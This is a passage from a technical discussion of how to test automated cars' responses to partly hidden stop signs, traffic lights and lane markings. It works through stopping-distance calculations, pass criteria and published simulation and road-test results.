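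The second term is the braking distance. A car travelling at v metres per second that slows at a constant rate a stops in v²/(2a) metres. The tyres limit a to roughly f × g, where g is 9.81 m/s². Substituting s/3.6 for v gives a braking distance of s²/(2 × 9.81 × 3.6² × f), or about s²/(254·f). The formula rounds 254 to 250, which makes the braking distance slightly longer.

At 48.29 km/h (30 mph) with a reaction time of 1 s, the car travels 13.4 m before it brakes. On dry asphalt, with a friction coefficient f = 0.75, it needs another 12.4 m to stop. Vassilev and colleagues give the total as 25.84 m. On wet asphalt, with f = 0.25, braking takes 37.3 m and the total is 50.72 m.

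The test used 25.55 m. The other exact distances reported also end in .55, so 25.55 m was probably the nearest point at which the simulation recorded a score. The difference of about 30 cm is negligible, but some of the assumptions behind the figure are very important.

The expected stopping distance depends partly on the assumed reaction time. Vassilev and colleagues cite a range of 0.5 to 2 s for human drivers, which would give a stopping distance of 19.1 to 39.3 m on a dry road. They cite averages of 0.82 to 0.93 s for automated vehicles from Google and Mercedes-Benz in California, so 1 s is a reasonable choice.

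The braking strength is harder to defend. With f = 0.75, the car brakes at about 7.2 m/s² until it stops. Vassilev and colleagues call this a "comfortable stop", but under UN Regulation No. 157, the risk of a collision is imminent if avoiding it requires braking at 5 m/s² or more. At 5 m/s², the stopping distance would be 31.4 m.

They also used the dry-road distance of 25.55 m for every run, including those in heavy rain, so a run that passed in the rain might not have left enough room to stop on a wet road. Any run that failed at 25.55 m would also have failed at the longer distance of 50.72 m.

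Even with the right values, the stopping distance gives only the latest point at which the car can start to react and still stop in time. A car that braked as late as possible at every sign would pass, but the ride would be very uncomfortable for its passengers.

### NIST's pass region

Vassilev and colleagues plot the five models' average detection confidence against the distance to the sign. Their "safety quadrant" is the part of the graph where the average is at least 0.75 and the car is still farther from the sign than its stopping distance. A pass requires the average to enter this region and then stay at or above 0.75 for the rest of the approach.

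Read strictly, the requirement that the average stay above 0.75 is too severe at long range. If the average rose above 0.75 at 60 m, dipped below it at 50 m and stayed above it from 45 m onwards, the run would fail, although the car had plenty of time to stop. A dip at 20 m would be much more serious.

The threshold of 0.75 is largely a convention. Vassilev and colleagues argue that it requires strong agreement among the models, which reduces false alarms, and that researchers commonly use thresholds between 0.70 and 0.80. They do not present it as a universal safety benchmark, and they did not derive it from how any car brakes. One car might begin to slow at a confidence of 0.4 and another only at 0.9.

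Averaging makes the 0.75 threshold stricter than it looks. Any score below 0.20 counts as zero, and if one of the five models misses the sign and scores zero, the other four must average about 0.94 for the group to reach the threshold. Four models at 0.90 and one at zero average 0.72 and fail, while five models at 0.76 pass.

The choice of threshold matters only for borderline runs. The ambulance run in good weather would have failed at any sensible threshold. In a run with a tree in front of the sign, the average confidence was about 0.70 at the stopping distance, so the result depends on the threshold. A tester can show how much the threshold matters by reporting the distance at which the average confidence passes each of several thresholds. If the tester has access to the car's software, the best threshold is the confidence at which that software starts to brake.

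Vassilev and colleagues describe good performance in the pass region as necessary but not sufficient for a safe outcome. But it isn't always necessary, because the car's map may already include the sign.

### The control run

The control run is the easiest source for the expected response, because the tester needs one anyway. If the car brakes early for every sign, it does so in both the control and occluded runs, so the early braking does not affect the difference between them.

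Comparing occluded runs with a control run cannot show that the unobstructed behaviour was right. A car that drives through a stop sign in plain view, and does so again when a van covers half of it, scores a difference of zero. The tester should first check the control run against the law or a physical limit. If the car fails that check, the occluded runs can't show how much of the sign it needs to see.

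Slowing down for an obstructed view may be correct, so not every difference from the control run is a fault. The stopping-distance formula helps to separate caution from overreaction. Suppose a van hides everything near a junction until the car is 20 m away. On dry asphalt, the car needs 25.84 m to stop from 30 mph (48 km/h), but only 20 m from 40.5 km/h. A car that slows from 48 to 40 km/h can therefore stop in time, so its response is appropriate even though it did not slow down there in the control run. A car that slows to 15 km/h has probably overreacted.

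### Measuring the response

The right measure depends on the target.

| Measure | Unit | How to obtain it | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset of braking | Metres or seconds before the target | Point where deceleration first exceeds a set level | Signs, road users |
| Strength of braking | m/s² | Average and highest deceleration | Signs, road users |
| Stopping position | Metres before or past the line | Position of the front bumper at standstill | Stop signs, signals |
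| Speed at impact | km/h | Speed at first contact with the target | Road users |
| Lateral offset | Metres | Distance from the car's centre to the lane's centre | Lane markings |
| Time to lane crossing | Seconds | Distance from wheel to line, divided by sideways speed | Lane markings |
| Speed against the limit | km/h above or below | Speed minus the limit, from where the limit begins | Speed limit signs |
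| Needless braking | Events per run, or km/h lost | Braking that nothing in the scene justifies | All targets |

Testers need to define when braking begins, because a car slows a little as soon as it stops accelerating. If one laboratory sets the threshold at a deceleration of 0.5 m/s² and another at 2 m/s², they may report different onset times for the same run.

For pedestrians and vehicles, impact speed is more informative than whether there was a collision. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 7.5 m/s² needs about 13 m to stop. If it starts braking 10 m from a pedestrian, it hits her at 24 km/h, and if it starts at 8 m, it hits her at 31 km/h. Both runs end in a collision, but the second is likely to injure her more severely.

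The two lane measures can rank the same cars differently. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a car 1.8 m wide that stays a steady 0.4 m off centre is in no danger of crossing the line. A car of the same width that is 0.1 m off centre and drifting towards the nearer line at 0.5 m/s will cross it in 1.5 s. Lateral offset alone would rank the drifting car as better.

Needless braking is easy to overlook because it rarely ends in a crash. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested eight openly available driving systems in simulation. When merging at a yield sign, one of them, Apollo, held back in 12.7% of test cases although it had room to go safely. Nothing hid the other vehicles in these tests. To measure needless braking in an occlusion test, the tester can add runs with the van but no sign.

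Thorn and colleagues recommend that test metrics contain no built-in thresholds. For example, a tester should record that braking began at 27 m rather than that it was "late". Other people can then apply their own tolerance to the same data.

### Response curves and the critical occlusion level

A response curve shows how one measure changes as the occlusion level rises. The table below gives invented results for a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph, with the stop line at the sign. The occlusion level changes during the approach, so the table lists its value when the car is 45 m from the sign, where it starts to brake in the control run.

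| Occlusion level (invented) | Braking starts | Average braking | Stopping position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control run) | 45 m | 2.0 m/s² | 0.5 m before the line |
| 20% | 44 m | 2.1 m/s² | 0.5 m before |
| 40% | 38 m | 2.4 m/s² | 0.4 m before |
| 60% | 27 m | 3.4 m/s² | 0.3 m before |
| 70% | 18 m | 5.1 m/s² | 0.2 m before |
| 80% | 11 m | 7.2 m/s² | 1.5 m past |
| 90% | Never | None | Does not stop |

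The stopping position barely changes up to 70% occlusion, because the car brakes harder to make up for starting late. The point where braking starts changes at much lower levels of occlusion. It moves by only 1 m between 0% and 20%, but by 11 m between 40% and 60%.

The critical occlusion level is the lowest level at which the response no longer meets the pass criterion. Here it depends heavily on the criterion:

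- If the car only has to stop by the line, it first fails at 80%.
- If it must also brake at no more than 5 m/s² on average, it first fails at 70%.
- If it must start braking within 10 m of where it did in the control run, it first fails at 60%.

All three figures describe the same seven runs, so a critical level is hard to interpret without its criterion. The spacing between tested levels also limits its precision. With the first criterion, the true limit is above 70% and no higher than 80%, and further runs at 72%, 75% and 78% would narrow that range.

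The 10 m in the last criterion is a tolerance, which determines whether the difference from the control run counts as a pass or a fail. It should be larger than the ordinary variation between repeated runs, or the car will fail by chance, but small enough to catch a dangerous delay. A car travelling at 30 mph needs 18 m to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s², so this car could start braking up to 27 m later than in its control run and still stop in time at that rate. By that standard, a tolerance of 10 m is cautious.

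A tolerance based only on the control run favours cars that always brake late. Suppose a second car starts braking at 28 m in its control run and at 20 m with the sign 60% hidden. It passes with a difference of 8 m, while the car in the table fails with 18 m, even though that car started braking 7 m earlier and stopped more gently. Adding a fixed limit on braking strength or onset would correct this.

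The tolerance should mainly limit differences in the harmful direction. A car that starts braking 15 m earlier behind the van than in its control run has not failed to respond to the sign. The tester can record the extra braking separately and judge whether it was needless.

A critical level from one set of runs measures perception capacity only in those conditions. To measure robustness, the tester has to repeat the series at night or in rain and see how far the curve moves.

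### Impossible tests and irregular curves

One of the two wrong verdicts that Li and colleagues warn against is a false rejection, in which the test demands something the vehicle could not have done. They cite an analysis that attributed 151 of 192 accidents from one automatic test generator to the surrounding vehicles. In an occlusion test, the same error would occur if a van hid the whole sign until the car was 12 m away. At 30 mph, a car braking at 7.2 m/s² needs 12.5 m to stop even with no reaction time, so it could pass only if it had already slowed down. If the tester did not expect it to slow down for the van, the failure reflects the van's position rather than the car's quality.

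A false acceptance occurs when the criterion is too loose. In an example from Li and colleagues, a car reaches a green light without having to change speed, so its success could be due to good driving or recklessness. Similarly, a car that stops behind a queue at a half-hidden stop sign may not have recognised the sign.

Their results also cast doubt on the assumption that a car which passes a hard test will pass easier ones. They made their tests harder by moving the other vehicles closer, which left less room to act. The four end-to-end systems sometimes passed a harder case but had a safety failure in an easier one. This happened in 1.7% to 7.3% of test cases in the scenarios where it occurred. Apollo, which is not end-to-end, did the same in 3.9% of lane changes.

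Li and colleagues did not vary occlusion, but a response curve for occlusion could be just as irregular. A van that hides 50% of a sign may cover the lettering, while a pole and a branch that together hide 60% may leave it readable. A tester who sees passes at 40% and 60% and moves on to 80% would miss a failure at 50%, which would be the critical level even though the car passed at 60%. Testers can guard against this only by testing the lower levels too and reporting every level tested alongside the critical one.

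## Partly hidden traffic signs and signals

Stop signs are convenient for occlusion tests because they stand still and always require the same response from a vehicle. On an ordinary street, branches, parked vehicles, snow, stickers and paint can hide part of the sign.

Much of the research on partly hidden signs uses single images. For *Training a Neural Network for Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification* (2025), researchers collected 5,746 pictures of fully visible and partly hidden signs to compare recognition models. Such tests measure only recognition, not how far away a car would be when it recognised the sign. The stop-sign simulation by Vassilev and colleagues at NIST also measured only recognition, but it recorded confidence against distance, so one can calculate whether the car could have stopped.

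### The simulated stop sign

Vassilev and colleagues' first set of simulations had 972 scenarios. They used three values each for cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction, and ran all 243 combinations under four conditions: a clear view of the sign, an ambulance causing "low" occlusion, an ambulance causing "moderate" occlusion, and the fire engine behind the sign. They labelled the fire engine "high" occlusion although it did not cover any of the sign, so only 486 scenarios had anything in front of the sign.

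The second set had 1,056 scenarios, with harsher weather and more obstructions, including a tree, a pole, a pedestrian and two kinds of bush. It also included signs with altered surfaces, such as vandalism might cause.

The five recognition models were two versions of YOLO, two of DETR, and RT-DETR. All are widely used to find objects in images, and all were trained on MS COCO, a general collection of photographs. A carmaker would train its own model on far more road scenes, so a production car might recognise the same partly hidden sign earlier.

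The table shows the runs with an ambulance or a tree that the researchers describe in detail. The last column gives the distance at which average confidence rose above 0.75 and stayed there.

| Experiment | Occluder | Conditions | Confidence at 25.55 m | Above 0.75 from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | Ambulance | Clear, daylight | Near 0 | 13.55 m |
| 325 | Ambulance | Rain, night | Near 0 | About 12.55 m |
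| 330 | Ambulance | Cloud and rain, daylight | About 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| 689 | Ambulance | Cloud, rain and fog, night | Near 0 | 11–12 m |
| 156 | Tree | Heavy cloud, rain and fog, low sun | About 0.70 | About 8 m |

Weather made little difference to the ambulance runs. Rain and fog at night shortened the recognition distance by about 2 m compared with a clear day, whereas adding the ambulance on a clear day shortened it by at least 12 m. The ambulance may have covered too much of the sign until the car was about 13 m away, in which case better recognition software would help little. This is a guess, because the researchers picked these runs as examples and there are no measured occlusion levels to check it against.

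With the sign behind the tree, average confidence at 25.55 m was far higher than with it behind the ambulance on a clear day, even though the weather was close to the worst the simulator can produce. Confidence passed 0.75 at 19.55 m, then fell well below that level and did not settle until about 8 m. Branches could cause this fluctuation by covering different parts of the sign as the car moves, but the weather could also cause it. Separating the two effects would require a run in the same weather without the tree.

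The dip from 0.68 to 0.55 in Experiment 325 may have come from one model rather than a general loss of confidence. A fall of 0.13 in the average of five scores is a fall of 0.65 in their total, which could happen if one model's score fell from 0.65 to zero and the others stayed the same. The models disagreed widely at that point. A car runs its own recognition software rather than the average of five models, so one car might have lost the sign completely on this approach while another had no trouble.

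Vassilev and colleagues describe a significant portion of the scenarios as robust, but they don't give separate results for the pole, the bushes and the pedestrian. Their simulations show that partly hiding a sign can delay its recognition until the car is too close to stop, but not how often this would happen.

### Braking after late recognition

In Experiment 117, the car was 13.55 m from the sign when average confidence passed 0.75, and it was travelling at 13.4 m/s. If it then takes t seconds to start braking, it has 13.55 − 13.4t metres left, and the deceleration it needs is:

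deceleration = 13.4² ÷ (2 × (13.55 − 13.4t))

With no delay, the car must brake at 6.6 m/s² to stop in time. The tyres can provide about 7.4 m/s² on dry asphalt, so the car could barely do so. After a delay of 0.5 s, it has less than 7 m left and needs about 13 m/s², which is more than the tyres can provide.

| Delay before braking | Deceleration needed | Speed at the sign with the hardest possible braking |
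|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 6.6 m/s² | Stops in time |
| 0.1 s | 7.4 m/s² | Just stops |
| 0.5 s | 13 m/s² | 20 mph |
| 0.82 s | 35 m/s² | 27 mph |
| 1 s | Over 600 m/s² | Almost 30 mph |

Vassilev and colleagues cite two average reaction times for automated vehicles, the lower of which is 0.82 s. A car with that reaction time would pass the sign at close to its original speed, even if it braked as hard as the road allowed.

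With a reaction time of 1 s, a car that first recognises a sign at 13.55 m can stop for it only at about 19 mph or less. If the ambulance did hide the sign until then, slowing down near the ambulance would have helped more than any improvement in the camera.

The calculation depends on the 0.75 threshold and on assumed values for friction and reaction time. Another NIST team has since written a test plan for comparing different braking forces in an automated vehicle, on a closed course or a real road (Guo, Kedia and colleagues, 2026, *Experimental Setup for the Comfort Evaluation in Automated Vehicle*). The plan is meant to assess passenger comfort, but stopping distances measured this way could replace the calculated ones.

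Measuring the stop itself is useful only if the car approaches fast enough. *Building a Winning Self-Driving Car in Six Months* (2018) describes how a student-built car called Zeus approached a stop sign in plain view ten times. It stopped 14 cm from the line on average, and never more than 29 cm from it. Zeus could recognise the sign at 30 m, but its top speed in these runs was 2.5 m/s, or under 6 mph. Braking at 2 m/s² from that speed takes only 1.6 m, so Zeus would probably have stopped just as well if the sign had been hidden until the car was 5 m away.

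### A person in front of a real sign

Vassilev and colleagues also drove a real car towards a stop sign with a person standing in front of it, once at 10 mph and once at 25 mph. A human controlled the car both times while the same five models processed the images from its camera. These runs measured how well the models recognised the sign on a real road, but again not how an automated vehicle would respond.

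At 10 mph, average confidence passed 0.75 about 28 m from the sign and mostly stayed high until 12 m. At about 10 m it fell from 0.85 to 0.15, then passed 0.75 again at about 7 m. The researchers call this unsafe, but the stopping distance at 10 mph is only 5.84 m, so even a car that stopped detecting the sign at 10 m and detected it again at 7 m could have stopped in time. After a reaction time of 1 s, it would need to brake at about 4 m/s², which is firm but well within the tyres' limits.

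Detection was much worse in the run at 25 mph. Average confidence was about zero from 39 m down to the stopping distance of just under 20 m, and the models agreed closely in missing the sign. Confidence passed 0.75 just before the car was 13 m away. From there, a car that reacted instantly would need to brake at 4.8 m/s² to stop at the sign. With a delay of 0.5 s, it would need 8.4 m/s², which is more than a dry road allows, so it would reach the sign still moving at about 9 mph.

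With one run at each speed and no measured occlusion level, it is hard to tell whether speed caused the difference. Motion blur, which CARLA's images do not include, could make a sign harder to recognise at 25 mph, but the person may also have hidden more of the sign in the faster run, or hidden it for longer. Vassilev and colleagues present the runs as qualitative support for the simulation, which seems about right. The runs confirm that the same kinds of failure can occur with a real camera, but not that the simulated distances are accurate.

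### Sign recognition in production cars

A tester usually can't read the detection confidence of a car bought from a dealer. The car may show a sign on the dashboard without responding to it, so the tester has to record the display and the response separately.

*Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) compared three production cars. Only the BMW identified fixed stop and give-way signs, and it did not act on them even with its driving assistance fully engaged. It also failed to identify a stop sign held by a school crossing guard. These cars are now several generations old, but a sign symbol on the dashboard is still weak evidence that a car will brake.

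In a more recent road test, the Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be found a similar gap with speed limits. It drove about 400 km with Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system that handles most driving tasks under human supervision. According to The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026), the car's screen showed that the system had recognised 30 km/h signs, but often displayed a limit of 50 km/h. The car broke the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches tested around Brussels and averaged 44 km/h. Johanna.be campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, so it is not a neutral tester, but it observed the driving first-hand.

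Those signs were in full view, but if a branch had covered half of each one, a tester who recorded only the car's speed might have blamed the branch. Speeding is also poor evidence of a missed sign because a car may exceed a limit it has detected. Tesla's *Article 39*, a request for European approval, says that the system will do this in certain cases to suit the surrounding traffic. Testers therefore need a control run with the signs uncovered, on the same road and in similar traffic, to measure how much of the excess speed comes from the occlusion.

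Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove three cars a total of just over 4,500 miles on ordinary roads to test how well they identify speed limits. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reports, for each car, the share of the distance over which the displayed limit was correct and the share of limit changes that the car displayed correctly.

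| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at limit changes |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

This shows how a scoring method can conceal missed signs, although it was not an occlusion test either. Suppose a car drives 10 km and passes ten speed limit changes. It misses one because a hedge covers the sign, and corrects itself 300 m later at the next sign. It has the right limit for 97% of the distance but at only 90% of the changes. An occlusion test should use the second score, because the sign matters most where the limit changes.

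For European approval, a speed-limit system must be right for at least 90% of a 250-mile test and must display a new limit within two seconds of passing the sign, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. At 30 mph, a car covers 27 m in two seconds. A system that recognised a half-hidden sign only 13 m before reaching it could therefore still display the limit in time, but recognising a stop sign that late would be dangerous.

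The European Union's rules for these systems state that signs may be missing, vandalised or damaged. They describe the technology as a "best-effort driver assistance system" and leave the driver responsible for obeying the limit. The rules therefore give testers little help in deciding how a system should respond to a badly hidden speed limit sign.

Researchers have tested production cars more often with deliberately defaced signs than with ordinary occlusion. They have designed printed patterns that stick to part of a sign and stop recognition software from finding it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried such patterns on four popular cars from model years 2023 and 2024. In the original studies, patterns made for one recognition model also worked on other models about half the time on average. On the production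 cars, only 2 of 30 combinations of pattern, sign and car had any effect. Both involved stop signs and the same car, which missed the sign in all three runs of each combination.

A printed pattern that covers a small part of a sign can prevent recognition because it is designed to confuse the software. Leaves or snow covering the same area might affect recognition much less. These results are therefore weak evidence of a car's critical occlusion level for natural obstructions. They also show that results from research models may not apply to production cars, which is a reason for caution about the NIST distances too.

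### Memory of a sign that has disappeared

Wang and colleagues suspected that the production cars did well partly because the cars stored detected signs in memory, so they tested this separately. They parked each car, displayed a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, and hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. They then drove past the place where the sign had been and watched the dashboard.

In every run, three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds. One of them retained both stop signs and speed limit signs, while the other two were tested only with speed limit signs. The fourth car had dropped its stop sign by 20 seconds, the shortest interval in the test. The usual method of tracking objects between camera frames keeps a lost object for at most about three seconds, so the three cars evidently used another method, apparently storing the sign's position and clearing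 it only after they had driven past.

The researchers drove at no more than 5 mph and recorded the car's display, not its braking. If the driving system uses the same memory, though, that memory could greatly change the result of an occlusion test. Suppose a stop sign is in plain view at 60 m and a van hides it completely from 40 m onwards. A car with this memory may still stop correctly, while one without it drives through. If the van hides the sign from the start of the approach, both cars may fail to stop.

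A car may need only a brief gap in the occlusion to recognise a sign. If it has 20 independent chances to recognise a sign behind moving branches, each with a 10% probability of success, the probability that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. In practice, the chances aren't independent, because a branch that hides the sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next. Even so, a car that stops at the sign every time could have very low average confidence over the whole approach.

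In the real-car runs at NIST, the models recognised the sign from 28 m to 12 m at 10 mph, so a car that remembered the sign could have ignored the later drop in confidence. At 25 mph, the models did not recognise the sign before the car was too close, so there would have been no earlier detection to remember.

Memory can also prolong errors. If the software briefly mistakes a red advertisement behind a branch for a stop sign, a car that remembers signs may continue to register a stop sign until it has driven past. Wang and colleagues show mathematically that memory makes it harder to hide a real sign but easier to create a false one. Test runs with the branches but no sign are therefore especially important for a car with this kind of memory.

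### Maps and other traffic

A detailed map can make up for a hidden sign by storing the position of the sign or its stop line. The car works out its own position by satellite navigation or by comparing its sensor data with the map, and the planning software then brakes for the stored line. Hiding the sign does not affect this process, but an error of half a metre in the car's estimated position would move the stop by about half a metre.

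Map quality varies from place to place. Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance told Auto Express that the Tesla the organisation tested struggled in the countryside, where the car's map data was not as good.

Some maps also use data on how other drivers behave. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, reports that systems from Mobileye, a supplier of driver assistance technology, would give less weight to a new sign that other vehicles had not obeyed. This protects against fake signs, but it could also lead the systems to discount a genuine temporary sign behind a bush, because drivers who missed the sign would not have obeyed it.

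Ismail also writes that if someone obscured a stop sign, a self-driving car would still sense the cross traffic and brake hard to avoid a crash. That may often be true, but braking for traffic is different from stopping at the sign. The car might stop beyond the line, and a van that hides the sign might also hide the crossing car. At an empty junction, the car would have no reason to stop, and a crossing cyclist might appear a second later.

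To learn whether a car responded to the visible part of a sign, a tester has to rule out the other explanations one at a time.

| Possible reason for a correct stop | Run that would test it |
|---|---|
| The sign is on the car's map | Remove the sign from a mapped junction on a closed track, or use a new sign at an unmapped place |
| The car saw the sign earlier | Hide the sign from before the car could first recognise it |
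| A vehicle was crossing | Repeat the run with an empty junction |
| The car ahead stopped | Repeat the run with no car ahead |
| The car read a stop line or lettering on the road | Cover the paint as well as the sign |

It is acceptable for a car to rely on its map or memory to stop. A test of whether the car is safe at a given junction should leave both switched on, because they are part of the system. The tester should decide beforehand whether to test the camera or the whole car.

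### Traffic lights

Partial occlusion is harder to make up for at a traffic light than at a stop sign because a map can store the light's position but not its current colour. An earlier detection of the colour also soon goes out of date. If a car detects a green light at 60 m and a truck then blocks its view, the light may be red by the time the car is 20 m away.

The occlusion level is also less informative for traffic lights. In an ordinary vertical light with three lamps, a branch over the top or bottom lamp hides about a third of the light, but when the light is red, only a branch over the top lamp hides the lit one. A car that detects two dark lamps might infer that the hidden one is lit, but a light with no power would look the same. A test report should state which lamp was lit and whether it was visible.

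A truck ahead can hide a traffic light as a car nears the stop line. Suppose the car's camera is 1.4 m above the road, and the back of a truck 4 m tall is 15 m ahead. The light hangs above the stop line, with its red lamp 5.85 m above the road and its green lamp at 5.15 m. The line of sight over the truck rises 2.6 m for every 15 m, so the centre of the red lamp comes into view when the light is 25.7 m away, and the centre of the green lamp at 21.6 m. Between those distances, a green light looks switched off.

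A car travelling at 30 mph that first detected the red lamp at 25.7 m would be slightly too close to stop in time on dry asphalt, however good its recognition software was. With a gap of 20 m to the truck, the lamp would come into view at about 34 m, which leaves enough room to stop. The expected response in this test should therefore include keeping a longer gap or slowing down before the lamp is visible.

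Some driving software tries to measure the occlusion for itself. Autoware, an open-source driving system, has a component for this, which Autoware Foundation's *autoware_traffic_light_occlusion_predictor* describes. It works as follows:

1. The component receives the region of the camera image that contains each traffic light.
2. It selects hundreds of pixels in that region and projects them into three-dimensional space.
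3. It counts how many of them are blocked, from the camera's viewpoint, by points in the point cloud that the vehicle's sensors have measured.
4. The blocked share is the occlusion ratio. If the component judges the light to be occluded, it changes the colour and shape to "unknown" and sets the confidence to 0.0.

This design is cautious because it discards readings that might be wrong, but it could also discard a correct one, for example when a truck covers the two lower lamps and the red lamp above them is plainly lit. The car's critical occlusion level would then depend more on a software threshold and on how the planning software treats an unknown light than on how well the camera can read a partly hidden one. The component also relies on measured points, so it would underestimate the occlusion if a thin branch fell between the beams of a sparse lidar.

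A patent, *Traffic light occlusion detection for autonomous vehicle*, describes a related method. The car converts its sensor's point cloud into an image in which each pixel holds a distance, then looks for regions at or beyond the expected distance to the light. Anything much closer could be blocking the view. The patent's claims and the description of Autoware's component provide no evidence of how a car drives when a light is partly hidden.

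Such evidence would require a test with both red and green lights behind the same occluder. A car that treats every obscured light as red will pass all the runs with a red light, but it will also stop at green lights, where the driver behind may not expect it. In some runs, the light should change from green to red while it is out of view, because a car that relies on its memory of the green light would fail only in those runs.

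## Partly hidden lane markings

A car needs lane markings for as long as it steers, whereas it has to recognise a stop sign only once. Broken lines on US highways typically have 10 ft of paint followed by a 30 ft (9 m) gap, so a car has to steer across gaps even when no markings are hidden. A test of hidden markings measures how much longer the gap can become before the car leaves its lane, and whether the car slows down or warns the driver first.

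### How paint becomes steering

A lane-keeping system usually works in four steps. It detects the markings in the camera image and fits a curve to the line on each side. It uses the curves to estimate the car's offset from the centre of the lane and its heading, which is the angle between the car and the lane. It then steers to reduce both.

A simple version of the fitted curve is:

y = d + θx + x²/(2R)

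Here y is the sideways distance from the car's centreline to the marking x metres ahead, d is the sideways distance to the marking beside the car, θ is the heading in radians and R is the radius of the bend in metres.

| Step | A stretch is missing | One side is missing | A false line appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the markings | Finds paint only before and after the gap | Finds one line | Finds an extra line, or the false line instead of the real one |
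| Fit a curve | Bridges the gap or extends the visible part | May copy the visible line across at an assumed lane width | May bend towards the false line or switch to it |
| Estimate offset and heading | Becomes less certain, especially about the bend ahead | Gets the offset wrong if the lane is wider or narrower than assumed | Gets both wrong, possibly with high confidence |
| Correct the steering | Relies on an extended or outdated curve | May hold the car off centre | May steer along the false line |

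The far end of a lane line carries most of the information about a bend, so the effect of a missing stretch depends on where it is. Suppose the road bends with a radius of 300 m, and the system knows its offset and heading exactly but misplaces the farthest visible paint by 5 cm. If that paint is 40 m ahead, the system's curvature estimate is wrong by about 2%. If leaves hide everything beyond 10 m, the same 5 cm error makes the estimate wrong by 30%.

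When a system can detect only one lane line, its error in locating the lane centre depends on the difference between the assumed and actual lane widths. A system that assumes a width of 3.6 m in a lane that has narrowed to 3.2 m will place the centre 20 cm too far from the detected line.

A false lane line is potentially worse than a missing one. The system can detect that it has lost the lane when paint disappears, but it may mistake a dark, straight tyre mark for a real marking and give no warning.

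### How soon the car leaves the lane

A car 1.9 m wide, centred in a lane 3.6 m wide, has 0.85 m of clearance on each side. If it travels at 20 m/s (45 mph) with an uncorrected heading error of one degree, it moves sideways at 20 × sin 1°, or 0.35 m/s. It therefore reaches the line in about 2.4 s, after travelling 49 m.

The same error moves the car only 16 cm sideways over the 9 m gap in a broken line, so ordinary gaps do little harm. Halving the speed doubles the time to 4.9 s.

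A car that cannot see the markings has much less time on a bend than on a straight road. If it goes straight on where a bend with a radius of 300 m begins, it drifts 0.85 m from the lane centre after about 23 m, or 1.1 s. A hidden stretch that is harmless on a straight road could therefore be dangerous on a bend at the same occlusion level. A test report should give the length of the hidden stretch, the speed and the radius of the bend.

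### Covered, worn and misleading markings

Strictly speaking, a lane marking is occluded only when something such as snow, leaves or a vehicle ahead covers paint that is otherwise intact. Where the paint has faded or worn away, nothing is blocking the camera's view. Tyre tracks, sealed cracks and shadows can resemble a lane marking, but the real one may be in full view next to them.

Tests often mix covered paint, worn paint and cracks that resemble paint, although these call for different abilities. A car can cope with covered paint by using other evidence of where the lane is. It may be able to follow worn paint if its camera is sensitive enough to faint contrast, but a more sensitive camera could also make the car more likely to follow a crack.

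A vehicle ahead is the easiest of these occluders to calculate. If it is centred in the same lane and at least as tall as the camera, it hides both lines on a straight road beyond this distance from the camera:

distance = gap to the vehicle × lane width ÷ vehicle width

In a 3.6 m lane, a 1.9 m wide car 30 m ahead of the camera hides the lane lines beyond 57 m. At 10 m, it hides them beyond 19 m. Following too closely therefore hides the distant markings that the system needs for the next bend.

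Snow can cover lane markings completely. *SnowyLane* (2025) presents a system that instead detects delineators, the upright posts beside many rural roads, and fits a smooth curve to them to infer the path of the lane. The researchers trained and tested it on 80,000 synthetic images with different amounts of snow and light. It was much more robust than existing lane detectors, particularly in heavy snow, but the study measured only recognition and did not use the system's output to steer a car.

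### Misleading marks in a simulator

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LanEvil*, studied all three kinds of problem under the name "environmental illusions". They built 94 road scenes in the CARLA simulator, covering 14 types of illusion in four categories.

The researchers first tested recognition alone, using five lane detectors. One classifies every pixel as paint or background, another finds key points and groups them into lines, and a third starts from a set of predefined lines. The fourth picks the most likely position of each line in every row of the image, and the fifth estimates the curve directly. They also tested one detector on 1,400 real photographs with illusions.

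| Category | Illusions | Accuracy lost in simulation (average of five detectors) | Accuracy lost in real photographs (one detector) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | Cracks, repairs, tyre marks, guard rails | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| Traffic obstruction | Pedestrians, vehicles, bicycles | 2.9% | 8.6% |
| Shadow | Shadows of streetlights, fences, rails, wires | 7.4% | 13.6% |
| Reflection | Sunlight, streetlights, vehicle surfaces | 6.8% | 12.8% |

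Traffic obstruction is the only category that consists mainly of occlusion. It did less harm than shadows or reflections, but the traffic may have hidden only a small amount of paint, so the result does not show that cars handle hidden paint better than shadows.

GANet, a detector that works with key points, lost the most accuracy on average, falling from 88.1% to 80.6% with the illusions. It was still more accurate with them than any other detector was without them. SCNN lost the least, but started at only 69.4%. Ranking the detectors by loss alone would put SCNN first and GANet last, which is the wrong order for most purposes.

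Zhang and colleagues then ran closed-loop tests in which openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system, received scenes from the CARLA simulator and steered a simulated Audi in response. They chose eight cases, two from each category, and ran each five times with a speed limit of 45 mph. The car started 5 to 10 m before the altered stretch.

Openpilot counted as deceived if the car deviated sideways by more than 0.285 m within 2.5 s. With road damage, this happened in 92.31% of frames. In the tyre-mark case, openpilot detected the lane incorrectly in nearly every frame and the car hit a wall.

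The threshold of 0.285 m comes from Sato and colleagues' 2021 study of attacks on automated lane centring. Zhang and colleagues also cite the road-design policy of the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials, but they do not derive the number. A car 2.13 m wide, about the width of a large car with its mirrors, has 0.285 m on each side when centred in a 2.7 m lane, so the threshold is probably the point at which such a car would touch the line on a narrow local road. The 2.5 s matches the reaction time that US road designers assume for drivers.

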